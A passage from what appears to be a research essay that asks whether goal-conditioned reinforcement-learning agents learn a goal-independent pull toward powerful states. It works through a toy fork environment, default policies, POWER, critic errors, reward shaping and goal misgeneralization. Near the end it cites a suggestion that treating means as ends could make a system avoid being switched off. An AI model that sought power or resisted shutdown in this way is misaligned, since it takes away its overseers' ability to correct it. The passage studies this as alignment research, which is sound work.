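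If we train this model on the fork's correct values, it at first rates the hub above A even when the goal is A, so an agent using its predictions would turn right for every goal. The agent would start turning left for A once the model had learned about a fifth of the goal-specific differences and about two thirds of the average. At the end of training, the shared number for the hub is 0.54, so even this model stores only part of the hub's average of 0.675 there. The numbers for the pairs make up the rest.

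The model's result depends on assuming a shared number. An agent with 24 separate cells would learn the average and the differences at the same rate, so the argument assumes part of what premise 1 is supposed to establish.

If the network starts by predicting 0 everywhere, the goal-averaged values account for 61% of the squared error in the fork, but 46 of those percentage points come from m, which is the same in every state and so can't favour the hub. Only 15 come from b(s), compared with 38 from h(s,g).

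Another problem is that an agent learning from reward doesn't start with the correct values, since its values depend on what it can already do. Suppose all six states in the fork are goals and the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in its goal state. An agent that ignores its goal is always in exactly one state, so it satisfies exactly one goal at each step. Its total value across the goals is therefore 10 from every state, and its average value is the same everywhere. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* derives the general result that the suitably scaled values of a fixed policy form a probability distribution over goals. An agent that adapts perfectly to its goal has a total of 37 from the hub but only 10 from A. In this setting, b(s) can't differ between states until the agent has learned to act at least somewhat differently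 for different goals.

The claim that goal-conditioned value networks learn the average first is therefore a conjecture. Matthews and colleagues found that rough learning came before precise learning, but LEO's rough learning was about how to reach particular goals. One could test the claim directly by saving copies of a network throughout training, splitting each copy's predictions into the four parts, and checking which part approached its final form first.

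### Looking for a separate component

One way to look for b(s) inside a network is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from the network's internal activity. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used linear probes on a network trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The recordings didn't label the current subgoal, but the probes partly recovered it, and their accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers.

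A successful probe for b(s) would be weak evidence that the network keeps a separate part for it, because b(s) depends only on the state and a probe might calculate it from any layer that represents the state well. The result would be more informative if a probe trained on some goals gave the same reading for a state when the goal changed, and if it predicted the plain average better than averages with other weights.

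Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on what the network does. *STAGE* (2026) describes such a case in OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot from images and instructions. In 100 examples, the experimenters took internal activity from runs with a different target and inserted it at one layer. A probe could read the relevant information, but the robot's action moved towards the one for the other target in only 37% of the examples. The experimenters call this a preliminary check.

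Ablation, which means removing a component, tests whether the network uses it. If the component really stores b(s), removing it would lower the hub's value in the fork by 0.257 for all four goals and leave h(s,g) unchanged. This might not show up in the agent's success rate, because without the average the agent still turns left for A, turns right for the other goals, and leaves the hub by the correct exit. Strengthening the component would be more revealing. If we added another quarter of the goal-averaged value to each entry, an agent with goal B would wait at the hub indefinitely. To make an agent with goal A turn right, we would have to add about 2.4 times the average.

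The insertion used in *STAGE* is called activation patching. An experimenter records part of a network's activity in one run and copies it into another. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to find which small units of a language model carry the goal. Unlike those units, a part that stores b(s) should change nothing when copied between two runs with different goals and the same state. Copying it from a run at the hub into a run at A should raise the predicted value by 0.425 for every goal.

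The closest experiments used networks that choose actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) patched a language model between situations that differed in the position of either the agent or its goal. Patching one layer never changed the chosen action in 456 runs, while patching all layers always did. In 144 control runs, the action stayed the same, as it should have. The information that determined the action was apparently not confined to any of the three layers tested individually. This doesn't rule out a separate component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that patching can miss a mechanism that has backup copies or is spread across many units, so patching evidence is more convincing when combined with ablation and controls.

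In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) copied activity from one task into robot controllers that were facing a different scene and instruction. The controller π0.5 reproduced the first task's movements in 99.6% of episodes, and SmolVLA did so in 52.1%. But the copied activity included information about the first scene as well as the first task. When the experimenters moved an object by 10 to 15 cm, a physical arm still released its grip at the old location in all 50 trials. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the controllers have a part that is common to all tasks.

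In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), changing a single internal activation could redirect a simulated mouse to a new place in its maze. If that place was too far from the route to the top right, the mouse went to the top right instead, where its goal had usually been in training. The network therefore has a default destination, but its training history explains that default without any measure of power.

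*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) studies goal-conditioned value functions without looking inside the networks. For every goal on a small grid, Dash traced where the agent would go from each cell if it always made the highest-valued move. Some paths ended in a loop or at a cell that was not the goal. An oversized b(s) could cause such failures by drawing the agent to the same central cells whatever its goal. A poorly learned h(s,g) could also cause them, and this explanation fits one of Dash's findings. In the main experiment, of the goals that the agent would enter from at most half of the neighbouring cells, 92% had low success rates. Checking whether failed paths for different goals end in the same places, and whether b(s) is highest there, would help to separate the two causes.

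## The shared policy: what the agent tends to do whatever its goal

A network trained on many goals could also learn a habit that it uses across goals. In the fork, turning right is the best first move for three of the four goals, so the agent could learn to turn right by default and make an exception for goal A. Like the goal-averaged value, this habit would not depend on the goal, as premise 1 requires. But it would consist of a probability for each move, with no estimate of how good the hub is.

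### The policy closest to all the others

The default policy π0(a|s) does not receive the goal and summarises what the agent does across goals. To find the best summary, we need a measure of how far it is from the agent's policy for one goal, π(a|s,g), or π_g for short. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_g‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|s,g) ln [π(a|s,g) / π0(a|s)]

The divergence is 0 if the two policies agree. It grows as the agent more often takes actions that the default makes unlikely, and it is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the default gives zero probability.

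The best default has the smallest average divergence over the goals. Let m(a|s) be the mean of π(a|s,g) over goals. Splitting the logarithm turns the average divergence into two terms:

E_g Σ_a π(a|s,g) ln π(a|s,g) − Σ_a m(a|s) ln π0(a|s)

The default π0 appears only in the second term, which equals the entropy of m plus KL(m‖π0). The divergence is never negative and is zero when π0 = m, so the best default is m, the mixture of the agent's policies for its separate goals.

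At the start of the fork, this mixture turns right with probability 3/4. The divergence is 0.29 for B, C and D and 1.39 for A, an average of 0.56. A default that turned left and right equally often would have a divergence of 0.69 for every goal.

The default policy at a state should weight each goal by how often it brings the agent there. A skilled agent with goal A never visits the hub, so the default there takes each of the three exits with probability 1/3 and never waits. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) derives this weighting for the general case. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) instead weights each goal by how often the trainer sets it, so its default at the hub also includes what the agent would do there if its goal were A. If the agent would wait there, this default waits a quarter of the time.

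The map determines how much the policies for different goals have in common. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hindsight Policy Gradients* that if the route to a distant goal passes through a nearer one, a policy likely to follow the whole route may also be likely to follow its first part when given the nearer goal. In the fork, the routes to B, C and D share only the first turn.

### How a default influences action

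Suppose that training charges the agent for departing from the default. In each state, the agent then does best to maximise expected value minus a price τ times the divergence:

Σ_a π(a|s,g) Q(s,a,g) − τ KL(π_g‖π0)

Here Q(s,a,g) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The policy that maximises this is

π(a|s,g) ∝ π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a,g)/τ)

where ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The default sets the initial odds of each action, and the goal multiplies them. If the goal is uninformative, so that every action has the same Q, the multipliers cancel out and the agent follows the default. In the fork, it would turn right three times out of four.

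With goal A, turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right is worth 0. By default, the agent is three times as likely to turn right as left, and the goal multiplies the odds of turning left by exp(0.9/τ). The agent is more likely to turn left than right only if exp(0.9/τ) is greater than 3, which requires τ to be below 0.9/ln 3, or about 0.82. When τ is 1, it turns left 45% of the time. With an even default, it would turn left 71% of the time.

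An agent like this has a tendency that operates without a goal and can also override one, so premises 3 and 4 hold for it. How strongly they hold depends on how much performance on its goal the agent gives up to follow the tendency, and several research groups have built agents that give up some.

### Agents built with a default policy

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, were trying to fix a common problem, which is that an agent often learns several tasks together less well than it learns them separately. They gave each task its own policy, π_i, and trained a shared policy to imitate all of them. At the same time, they charged the task policies for departing from the shared one. For each task, the total to maximise was

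E Σ_t γ^t [ R_i − c_KL ln(π_i/π0) − c_Ent ln π_i ]

The last term rewards an agent for varying its actions. Without it, if the agent solves an easy task first, the default can converge to that task's policy, and the policies for all the other tasks can then do the same before the agent has found any reward in the harder ones. The term also weakens the default. If it has the same weight as the penalty for departing from the default, default odds of 3 to 1 between two actions count as only 1.7 to 1.

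The simplest test used two rooms joined by a corridor, with a different goal location for each task. The default took the agent's previous move into account, and in the corridor it learned to keep going in the same direction. Agents trained this way learned faster than agents that learned each task alone. The penalty weight for departing from the default was 0.2, and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the fork, an agent with a fixed default and the same penalty weight would still turn left for goal A 97% of the time. The larger experiments used penalty weights between 0.0003 and 0.003, although their rewards were on other scales.

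Teh and colleagues tested Distral on three-dimensional games. On eight mazes, every version learned faster and finished with higher scores than the three standard methods they compared it with. On eight games of laser tag, which differed much more from one another, Distral was not significantly better than training a separate agent for each game. A default policy helps more when the tasks call for similar behaviour.

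Some versions use the shared policy to compute a score for each action, then add a correction for the task. This resembles the earlier split for values, and it satisfies premise 1 by construction.

Distral's default doesn't receive the identity of the task. Galashov and colleagues made such restrictions the centre of their method. They trained agents to maximise

E Σ_t γ^t [ r_t − α KL(π(a_t|x_t)‖π0(a_t|x_t^D)) ]

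where x_t is everything the agent has observed and x_t^D is the part that the default receives. If the default received everything, it could simply copy the agent, and the charge would no longer encourage the agent to behave similarly in different situations.

In the experiments with simulated bodies, the default usually received only the body's own state, such as its joint angles. Using this default considerably sped up learning for a four-legged body and a humanoid when rewards were rare. It made little or no difference when rewards were frequent or the body was a simple ball. When a four-legged agent went from target to target, its divergence from the default was low while it walked and rose sharply near each target, where it had to stop and turn. A default learned on one task also sped up learning on another, and it helped more when the two tasks called for similar movements.

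The experimenters then gave agents in 30 three-dimensional games a choice of 648 actions. One default policy received no information, so it could only record how often the agent took each action. It moved forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and it tended to turn right. Agents with this default beat agents with a uniform one, but the advantage disappeared when the experimenters went back to a smaller set of actions chosen by hand. These habits satisfy the definition of a default policy, but they have little to do with power. Walking or moving forward helps an agent get almost anywhere, including into a dead end.

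InfoBot is closer to the question because it identifies the states where the goal matters. Goyal and colleagues trained agents to maximise

E[r] − β I(A;G|S)

The mutual information between action and goal, I(A;G|S), measures how much the goal reveals about what the agent will do in a given state. It equals the average divergence from the mixture, so it is 0.56 at the start of the fork. In practice, training limited how much information about the goal could pass through an internal code, which also limits how much can reach the actions.

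The agent learned habits and departed from them only where that earned enough extra reward. In one test, it had to find an object somewhere in nine connected rooms. After training on small rooms, InfoBot succeeded in 81% of attempts in medium-sized rooms and 61% in large ones, compared with 56% and 36% for a standard goal-conditioned agent. With the penalty for using goal information set to zero, InfoBot's success rates fell to 44% and 24%, so the improvement came from the penalty, not the network's design. The InfoBot agent went from doorway to doorway and kept to the middle of the rooms, where it could see everything. This looks more like a habit of seeking useful positions than the forward movement in the games did, but Goyal and colleagues did not test whether the agent still did this when it didn't help reach the goal.

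Later researchers have changed what information the default receives and where the default comes from. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports better results when defaults have partial rather than full information. *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers had chosen what to hide by intuition, and proposes learning this from data. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) penalizes the default for complexity instead of hiding information from it. If the goal is part of the input, this default could turn left for A, as long as encoding the exception adds little enough complexity.

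The divergence can also be measured in either direction. Galashov and colleagues swapped the two policies in the formula and found no significant difference on the task they tried. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) trains a default to guide a planning agent, and there the direction mattered more. With one direction, the agent found solutions faster on some tasks but could do worse on tasks that required precision, such as balancing.

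*Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes Distral's default as more or less the union of the task policies, because a task policy receives an infinite penalty for taking any action to which the default gives zero probability. So at the fork, a default learned from all four goals must give the left turn some probability as long as the agent still turns left for goal A.

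Recent papers still use these methods. *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) distils policies for single tasks into one robot policy, and *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the divergence to coordinate two policies for the same task, one concerned with reward and the other with punishment. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which is about agents that operate websites, the default can come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) applies the exponential rule to training language models, where a large enough penalty for diverging from the original model can preserve its abilities on other tasks. A default taken from an outside source like these is not a mixture over the agent's own training goals, so the derivation above doesn't determine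 which actions it favours.

### When using the goal has a price

The threshold of 0.82 assumes the default stays fixed at 3/4. In Distral and in the methods of Galashov et al. and Goyal et al., the default and the agent change together. We can calculate the result in the fork by finding the default and the four goal-specific policies that jointly maximise reward minus the charge.

| Price τ | Goal A: left turns with a fixed default | Learned default: right turns | Goal A: left turns with the learned default |
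|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% | 54% |
| 2 | 34% | 59% | 52% |
| 5 | 29% | 31% | 72% |
| 10 | 27% | 0% | 100% |

With a learned default, an agent whose goal is A turns left more often than right at every price, but only slightly more often at prices between 1 and 2. At prices above about 8, an agent turns left whatever its goal is.

This happens because the agent is penalized for using its goal to pick an exit at the hub, while at A it has nothing left to decide. An agent that ignored its goal would earn 0.225 on average by always turning left, but only 0.2025 by turning right and always taking the same exit, because it would reach its goal equally often, though one step later. A heavy penalty for using the goal therefore discourages the agent from moving to positions with many options.

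InfoBot's second stage turns the penalty for departing from the default into a bonus. Goyal and colleagues call a state where the agent departs from its default a decision state, such as the junction in a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar. They froze the trained network and trained a new agent on the ordinary reward plus a bonus based on how far the network diverged from its default in each state. In a maze of five rooms, the new agent succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 54% for an agent rewarded for curiosity. In a maze of three rooms, the curiosity-rewarded agent did slightly better, succeeding in 95% of attempts compared with 90%.

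In the fork, the equivalent bonus would be 0.56 at the start, 1.10 at the hub and 0 at the dead ends. The agent would then have a reason to go to the hub apart from its goal. Goyal and colleagues saw that an agent might pursue the bonus instead of the reward, so they made the bonus shrink each time the agent returned to a state. This shows that a record of where goals matter can be turned into a motive, but here the experimenters did that themselves, by adding the record to the reward. The first stage of training, which produced the record, had penalized the agent for being in those same states.

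### When habit and power disagree

In the fork, the default turns towards the hub, which also has a higher goal-averaged value than A. But the default doesn't always turn towards the state with the higher goal-averaged value, as an example in an appendix by Turner and colleagues shows. Four states are enough to reproduce their numbers. From the start, the agent can go to X or Y. From X it can go on to Y, and from Y to Z, but it can never go back. It can stay at X, Y or Z indefinitely. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. The agent is so far-sighted that only the long-run average reward matters, except to break ties.

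From X, the agent can settle in the best of three states, so the POWER of X is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. From Y, it can settle in the best of two, so the POWER of Y is 2/3. But going to X is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions, those in which X has the highest reward. If Y or Z has the highest reward, the agent reaches that state one step sooner by going straight to Y.

| First move | POWER of the state it leads to | Share of reward functions for which it is optimal |
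|---|---|---|
| To X | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| To Y | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two measures differ because POWER takes into account how much reward depends on the choice. If the agent goes to Y when X is best, it loses some reward at every later step. If it goes to X when Y or Z is best, it is delayed only briefly, which barely changes a far-sighted agent's average reward. Turner and colleagues write that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value, while the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

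The reversal doesn't depend on an unusual choice of rewards. For a far-sighted agent, X has at least as much POWER as Y under any distribution of rewards, because every state where the agent could settle after going to Y is also open to it after going to X.

The same thing happens with an agent trained on named goals. Suppose the goal is X, Y or Z with equal probability, and reward and discounting work as they do in the fork. The goal-averaged value is 0.90 at X and 0.63 at Y, but the default policy goes to Y two-thirds of the time.

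These would lead to different mistakes. If we gave each state a bonus of more than a third of its goal-averaged value, an agent with goal Z would go to X first and reach Z late. If we penalized the agent for departing from a fixed default, then with any penalty above 1.3, an agent with goal X would usually go to Y, from which it could never reach X.

Unequal rewards can also make the goal-averaged value and the default favor different moves in the fork. If the reward for reaching A is 10 instead of 1, the goal-averaged value of A rises to 2.5, well above the hub's 0.675. The default still turns right, toward the hub, three times out of four, because it depends only on how often the agent makes each move.

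Turner and colleagues also describe a case in which a far-sighted agent's habitual action does give it more POWER. If two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to give more POWER. The fork has this structure. They think such choices are reasonably common where actions can't be undone, so their example of habit and power diverging doesn't show that the two usually diverge.

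### Which of the two the argument needs

The argument for a default drive needs something shared across goals that both tracks power and influences what the agent does. A default policy consists of action probabilities, so it directly influences an agent trained to stay close to it. But it reflects what the agent does most often, which may not be what gives the agent power. The goal-averaged value is more closely tied to power, under the conditions set out earlier, but a network may use it only for prediction. Evidence from Distral or InfoBot that a shared policy affects behaviour therefore doesn't show that a shared value does.

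To conclude that an agent wants power, we would need to find something more like a value than a habit. An agent that wanted the hub would look for another way there if the usual route were closed. We could test this by swapping the two passages at the start of the fork, so that left led to the hub and right led to the dead end at A, and showing the agent the new layout. An agent with only a habit of turning right would now go to A, while one attracted to the hub would turn left.

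This test would not catch every habit. A default that received a picture of the surroundings might have learned to head for whichever passage had more doors beyond it, much as InfoBot's habit of moving between doorways carried over to larger rooms. The agent would then still head for the hub after it was moved. The environment with X, Y and Z would be a better test for this habit, which would usually take the agent to Y, whereas an attraction to power would take it to X.

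A habit could do harm even if the agent had no attraction to power. Ngo and colleagues' example of acquiring resources fits a habit at least as well as an average of values, because their reasoning rests on how consistently something went together with reward. If departing from habit were penalized heavily enough, an agent with a habit of acquiring resources might acquire them even when its current task gave it no reason to. But Ngo and colleagues have in mind a goal that the system plans towards, whereas a habit reflects only which moves were frequent in training. For their prediction to come true, the agent would also have to learn to pursue resources through moves that had seldom been rewarded in training.

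## Whether the shared part is knowledge or a want

A network that stores the goal-averaged value b(s) has a number that is high at the hub whatever the agent's goal is. Premise 3 is the further claim that this number steers the agent. According to the knowledge reply, the number is only a fact about the map, which the agent uses when its goal makes it relevant.

### The knowledge reply at its strongest

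The map and the agent's skill determine b(s), so an observer who didn't want to go anywhere could calculate it. A correct V(s,g) already includes b(s). For goal A, the goal-specific parts of the hub's value cancel its average and leave 0, so an agent that acts on correct values gets no extra push towards the hub. For b(s) to work as a want, the agent would have to add it to V(s,g) a second time.

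In actor-critic systems, engineers usually drop the critic once training ends. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes simulated walking robots whose policy network (the actor) turned the body's positions and movements directly into forces at the joints. A score stored only in the critic could affect such a robot after training only if it had changed the actor during training.

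### Subtracting the average from the return

Training changes the actor's adjustable numbers in the direction that raises its expected return. This direction, the policy gradient, is an average over the agent's moves of

(G − b(s)) ∇ ln π(a|s,g)

Here G is the return that followed the move, and ∇ ln π(a|s,g) is the change that would make the move more likely. The number subtracted from the return is called a baseline. It lets training compare a move with what usually happens in that state. We can use the goal-averaged value as the baseline and work out its average contribution:

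Σ_a π(a|s,g) b(s) ∇ ln π(a|s,g) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s,g) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. Schulman and colleagues prove the general result, in which the baseline can be any function of what happened before the move.

Suppose an agent at the start of the fork has goal A and turns left half the time, and one adjustable number sets its odds of turning left. Without a baseline, a left turn raises that number by 0.45 and a right turn doesn't change it, so the average increase is 0.225. If the baseline is the start's value averaged over goals, 0.8325, a left turn raises the number by 0.034 and a right turn raises it by 0.416, so the average increase is still 0.225.

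The individual updates are very different, though, and this can matter when experience is limited. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that, contrary to standard theory, the problem's curvature and the gradient noise do not explain how such agents learn. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that, for one family of methods, a value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. A baseline can therefore change how learning proceeds, but it does not systematically push the actor towards the hub.

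### How a mistaken critic can mislead an actor

Many training methods don't wait for the full return. They judge a move by the critic's estimate for the state it led to:

r + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g)

The last term is a baseline, so errors in it cancel on average. Errors in V(s′,g) don't cancel, because the next state depends on the move. Schulman and colleagues note that this estimate gives a biased gradient unless the critic is correct. Their method has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At 0 it relies on the critic's estimate for the next state, and at 1 it uses only the rewards that followed, minus a baseline.

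In the fork, suppose the critic has learned only the averages, so it values the hub at 0.675 and A at 0.25 even when the goal is A. With λ at 0, training credits a right turn with 0.9 × 0.675 = 0.61 and a left turn with 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.23, before subtracting the same baseline from both, so an agent with goal A would learn to turn right. With λ at 1, the right turn gets 0 and the left turn gets 0.9. If the agent always goes straight from the hub to one of the exits, the credits are equal at λ = 1/3, and training favours the left turn above that.

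This lets b(s) influence the actor, but only through an error that further training tends to remove. Each time an agent with goal A goes right and finds nothing, the critic's estimate for the hub falls. The error could survive if the agent learned early on to turn left and stopped visiting the hub with goal A. The critic would then have no new experience to correct it, but the actor would also be avoiding the hub.

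The actor and critic may also share part of their network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common design in which shared layers process the agent's observations and separate output layers produce actions and values. Training the critic changes the layers that the actor reads, and if the critic's errors dominate training, those layers can become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions. The shared layers could therefore give the actor access to a general score for each state, which it might or might not use. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an actor and critic with separate layers specialise in different information.

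Other agents keep using their value estimates after training. The LEO agents described earlier can act directly on their value estimates, with no separate actor. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches ahead while it plays and uses a value network to judge the positions where its search stops. The point about dropping the critic doesn't apply to these agents, and an inflated score for the hub would affect their choices immediately.

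The effect would still be that of a mistaken estimate. Suppose a network adds κb(s) to its correct value for every state, where κ is positive, and an agent at the hub with goal B uses these values at the end of its search. We saw earlier that a κ of 0.25 keeps the agent at the hub if it looks one move ahead. To keep it there, κ has to be above 0.50 if it looks two moves ahead, and above about 4 if it looks ten moves ahead. A longer search replaces more of the network's estimates with rewards the agent finds on the map, so the error matters less.

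### An actor and a critic that disagreed

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an actor whose behavior did not match its critic's valuation. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

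They then compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without the coin, at different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor followed these estimates, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, so an actor following the estimates would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

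This is evidence that an agent won't necessarily seek a state just because its critic scores that state highly. But actors can still have unwanted tendencies, as this one did when it ran past the coin. The agent also had only one goal, and nothing in its training separated the coin from the end of the level. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. Training on many goals can separate means from ends in a similar way, as the episodes with goal A do in the fork.

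Turner used the CoinRun result in a discussion with Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who had argued that trained agents can be expected to seek power in new situations. They assumed that an agent learns a goal that fits its training record and can be written as a reward function. When the discussion turned to value functions, Turner said he expected policies and value functions to diverge in practice, as they had in CoinRun. Another participant replied that the network labelled as the critic is irrelevant, because a value function can describe an agent that doesn't contain one, provided the agent acts consistently with it. Turner answered that we can nearly always find some reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, but this doesn't help us predict what the agent will do next.

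Both points limit what we can learn from a critic. The agent may still want the hub even if the critic scores it correctly, so we have to predict what the agent will do if it has that want, and then check its behavior.

### The same average as a potential and as a reward

The difference between using b(s) as knowledge and wanting it has an exact counterpart in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one kind of addition is safe. The trainer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

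γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. This never changes which policies are optimal. Any other addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless we know more about the environment, except for adjustments such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

The additions cancel along any path. The potential of each state after the first is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so only −Φ of the first state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this requires the potential to be bounded and, if episodes end, the final potential can't depend on the agent's actions. If it did, the agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential, so the final potential is usually set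 to zero.

We can now add κb(s) to the fork in both ways. The agent is at the hub with goal B. It gets its reward of 1 only once, but it can stay at B afterwards and keep collecting any bonus there.

| What the trainer adds | Return from waiting at the hub forever | Return from going to B and staying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9 |
| κb(s) at every step, as a reward | 6.75κ | 0.9 + 2.925κ |
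| γκb(s′) − κb(s) for every move, as a potential | −0.675κ | 0.9 − 0.675κ |

In the second row, an agent that waits at the hub collects a bonus of 0.675κ at every step, which adds up to 6.75κ. If it leaves for B, it collects 0.675κ once at the hub, then the discounted goal reward of 0.9, then 0.25κ at every step in B, which is worth 2.25κ from the hub. Waiting gives 3.825κ more in bonuses but loses the 0.9 goal reward, so the agent never leaves if κ is above about 0.235. In the third row, B is better by 0.9 for every κ.

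The same threshold applies at the start when the goal is A. Leaving out the bonus for the start, turning left earns 0.9 + 2.25κ, while turning right and waiting earns 6.075κ. An agent with κ above this threshold would go to the hub and stay there for all four goals, as premises 3 and 4 require.

A want below the threshold can exist without showing in the agent's behavior. An agent with κ = 0.2 would make the best move for every goal in the fork. But if the trainer halved the reward for reaching B, the agent would stay at the hub, where it could expect 1.35, instead of going to B for 1.04.

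How large κ has to be for the agent to stay at the hub depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.02, because the agent gives more weight to a bonus it can keep collecting. The threshold also depends on the goal reward being available only once. If the agent earned 1 for every step at its goal, and the bonus were κ times POWER, it would leave the hub unless κ were above 2.

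*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) helps explain the third row. It compares two agents that learn a value for each action in each state. One receives extra rewards based on a potential, while the other receives none but starts with its values raised by that potential. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections to their values. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their rule for choosing depends only on differences between the values in a state. Using b(s) as a potential is therefore like giving an agent with a new goal an initial guess that the hub is as useful as usual. If the goal was A, the agent might go to the hub at first, but with enough exploration it would learn to turn left. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence may not hold for neural networks or for policies that depend on the absolute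 size of values.

Schulman and colleagues interpret their method the same way, with the critic's estimates as the potential. When λ is 1, the potentials cancel, leaving only a baseline. A smaller λ shrinks later terms more than the potential requires, so the cancellation is incomplete. This is why the critic that had learned only averages could mislead the actor when λ was low. In ordinary actor-critic training, then, b(s) enters as a potential or as an error in the potential, and the agent never receives b(s) as a reward.

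### Slightly mistaking means for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward does include some value. They write r for the reward that expresses what people really want, and V\* for the value of each state under the best policy. A mistaken reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

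(1 − β) r + β V\*

At β = 0 there is no conflation, and at β = 1 the agent receives value as if it were reward.

The main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it has only a small probability ε of moving to the instrumental state at each step. The instrumental state gives a reward of −1 per step but leads to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M. After one step in the terminal state, the agent returns to the common state. The agent can choose to stay in the instrumental state, but that is its worst option because its average reward is then −1.

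If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the best policy keeps moving and gets an average reward of about 1.1 per step. The instrumental state has a high value because the reward of 20 is one step away. The mixed reward counts some of that value as reward for being in the state. With these numbers, an agent that maximises the mixed reward stays in the instrumental state once β is above about 0.13. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, the threshold is only 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove for this example that however small the conflation, as long as it doesn't shrink to zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy optimal under the mistaken reward.

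They think two properties make an environment sensitive to this mistake. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and it has high-value states with poor reward that the agent can visit often. The fork has both, since the agent can collect the goal reward only once but can wait at the hub forever without reward.

In the paper by Marklund and colleagues, the conflation comes from people. Trainers often add rewards for intermediate steps by hand. In one earlier case the paper describes, an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles. Rewards learned from human choices can have the same fault, because a person may choose vegetables over ice cream for later health while the learning system assumes that the person enjoys vegetables more. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this for people who compare single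 steps by immediate reward plus later value. If a standard method assumes that these people consider only immediate reward, then with enough data of the right kind it will learn the value function plus a constant. In their three-state example, this error is enough to make an agent stay in the instrumental state.

They also point to an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had to cross a ladder to get a key. It stayed on the top rung because its learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success. They suggest that the same mistake could make a system avoid being switched off even if its intended goal was to shut down. If the learned function rewarded each step towards shutdown, the system might prefer to keep taking such steps rather than shut down.

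These results concern agents that correctly maximise a mistaken reward. In the fork, the trainer rewards only the requested goal, so the agent itself would have to turn part of b(s) into something it pursues. The damage that a small conflation can do supports the claim that even a weak want of this kind could be dangerous, but the paper does not show whether training on many goals with an accurate reward would produce one.

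### Making the hub useless

We can test for such a want by making the hub useless after training. Psychologists run a similar test on animals by removing the value of an outcome the animal has learned to work for. Here, an experimenter seals the hub's three exits and opens a corridor from the start that leads to B, C and D in four moves. The agent sees the new layout and starts with goal B, which makes the corridor worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

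| Why the agent used to go to the hub | First attempt after the change | After more training | What it predicts about reaching B through the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| It planned a route to its goal | Takes the corridor | Takes the corridor | Correct from the start |
| It had stored a high value for the hub | Goes to the hub | Takes the corridor | Wrong at first, then correct |
| It wanted to be at the hub | Goes to the hub | May still go to the hub | Correct, but it goes anyway |

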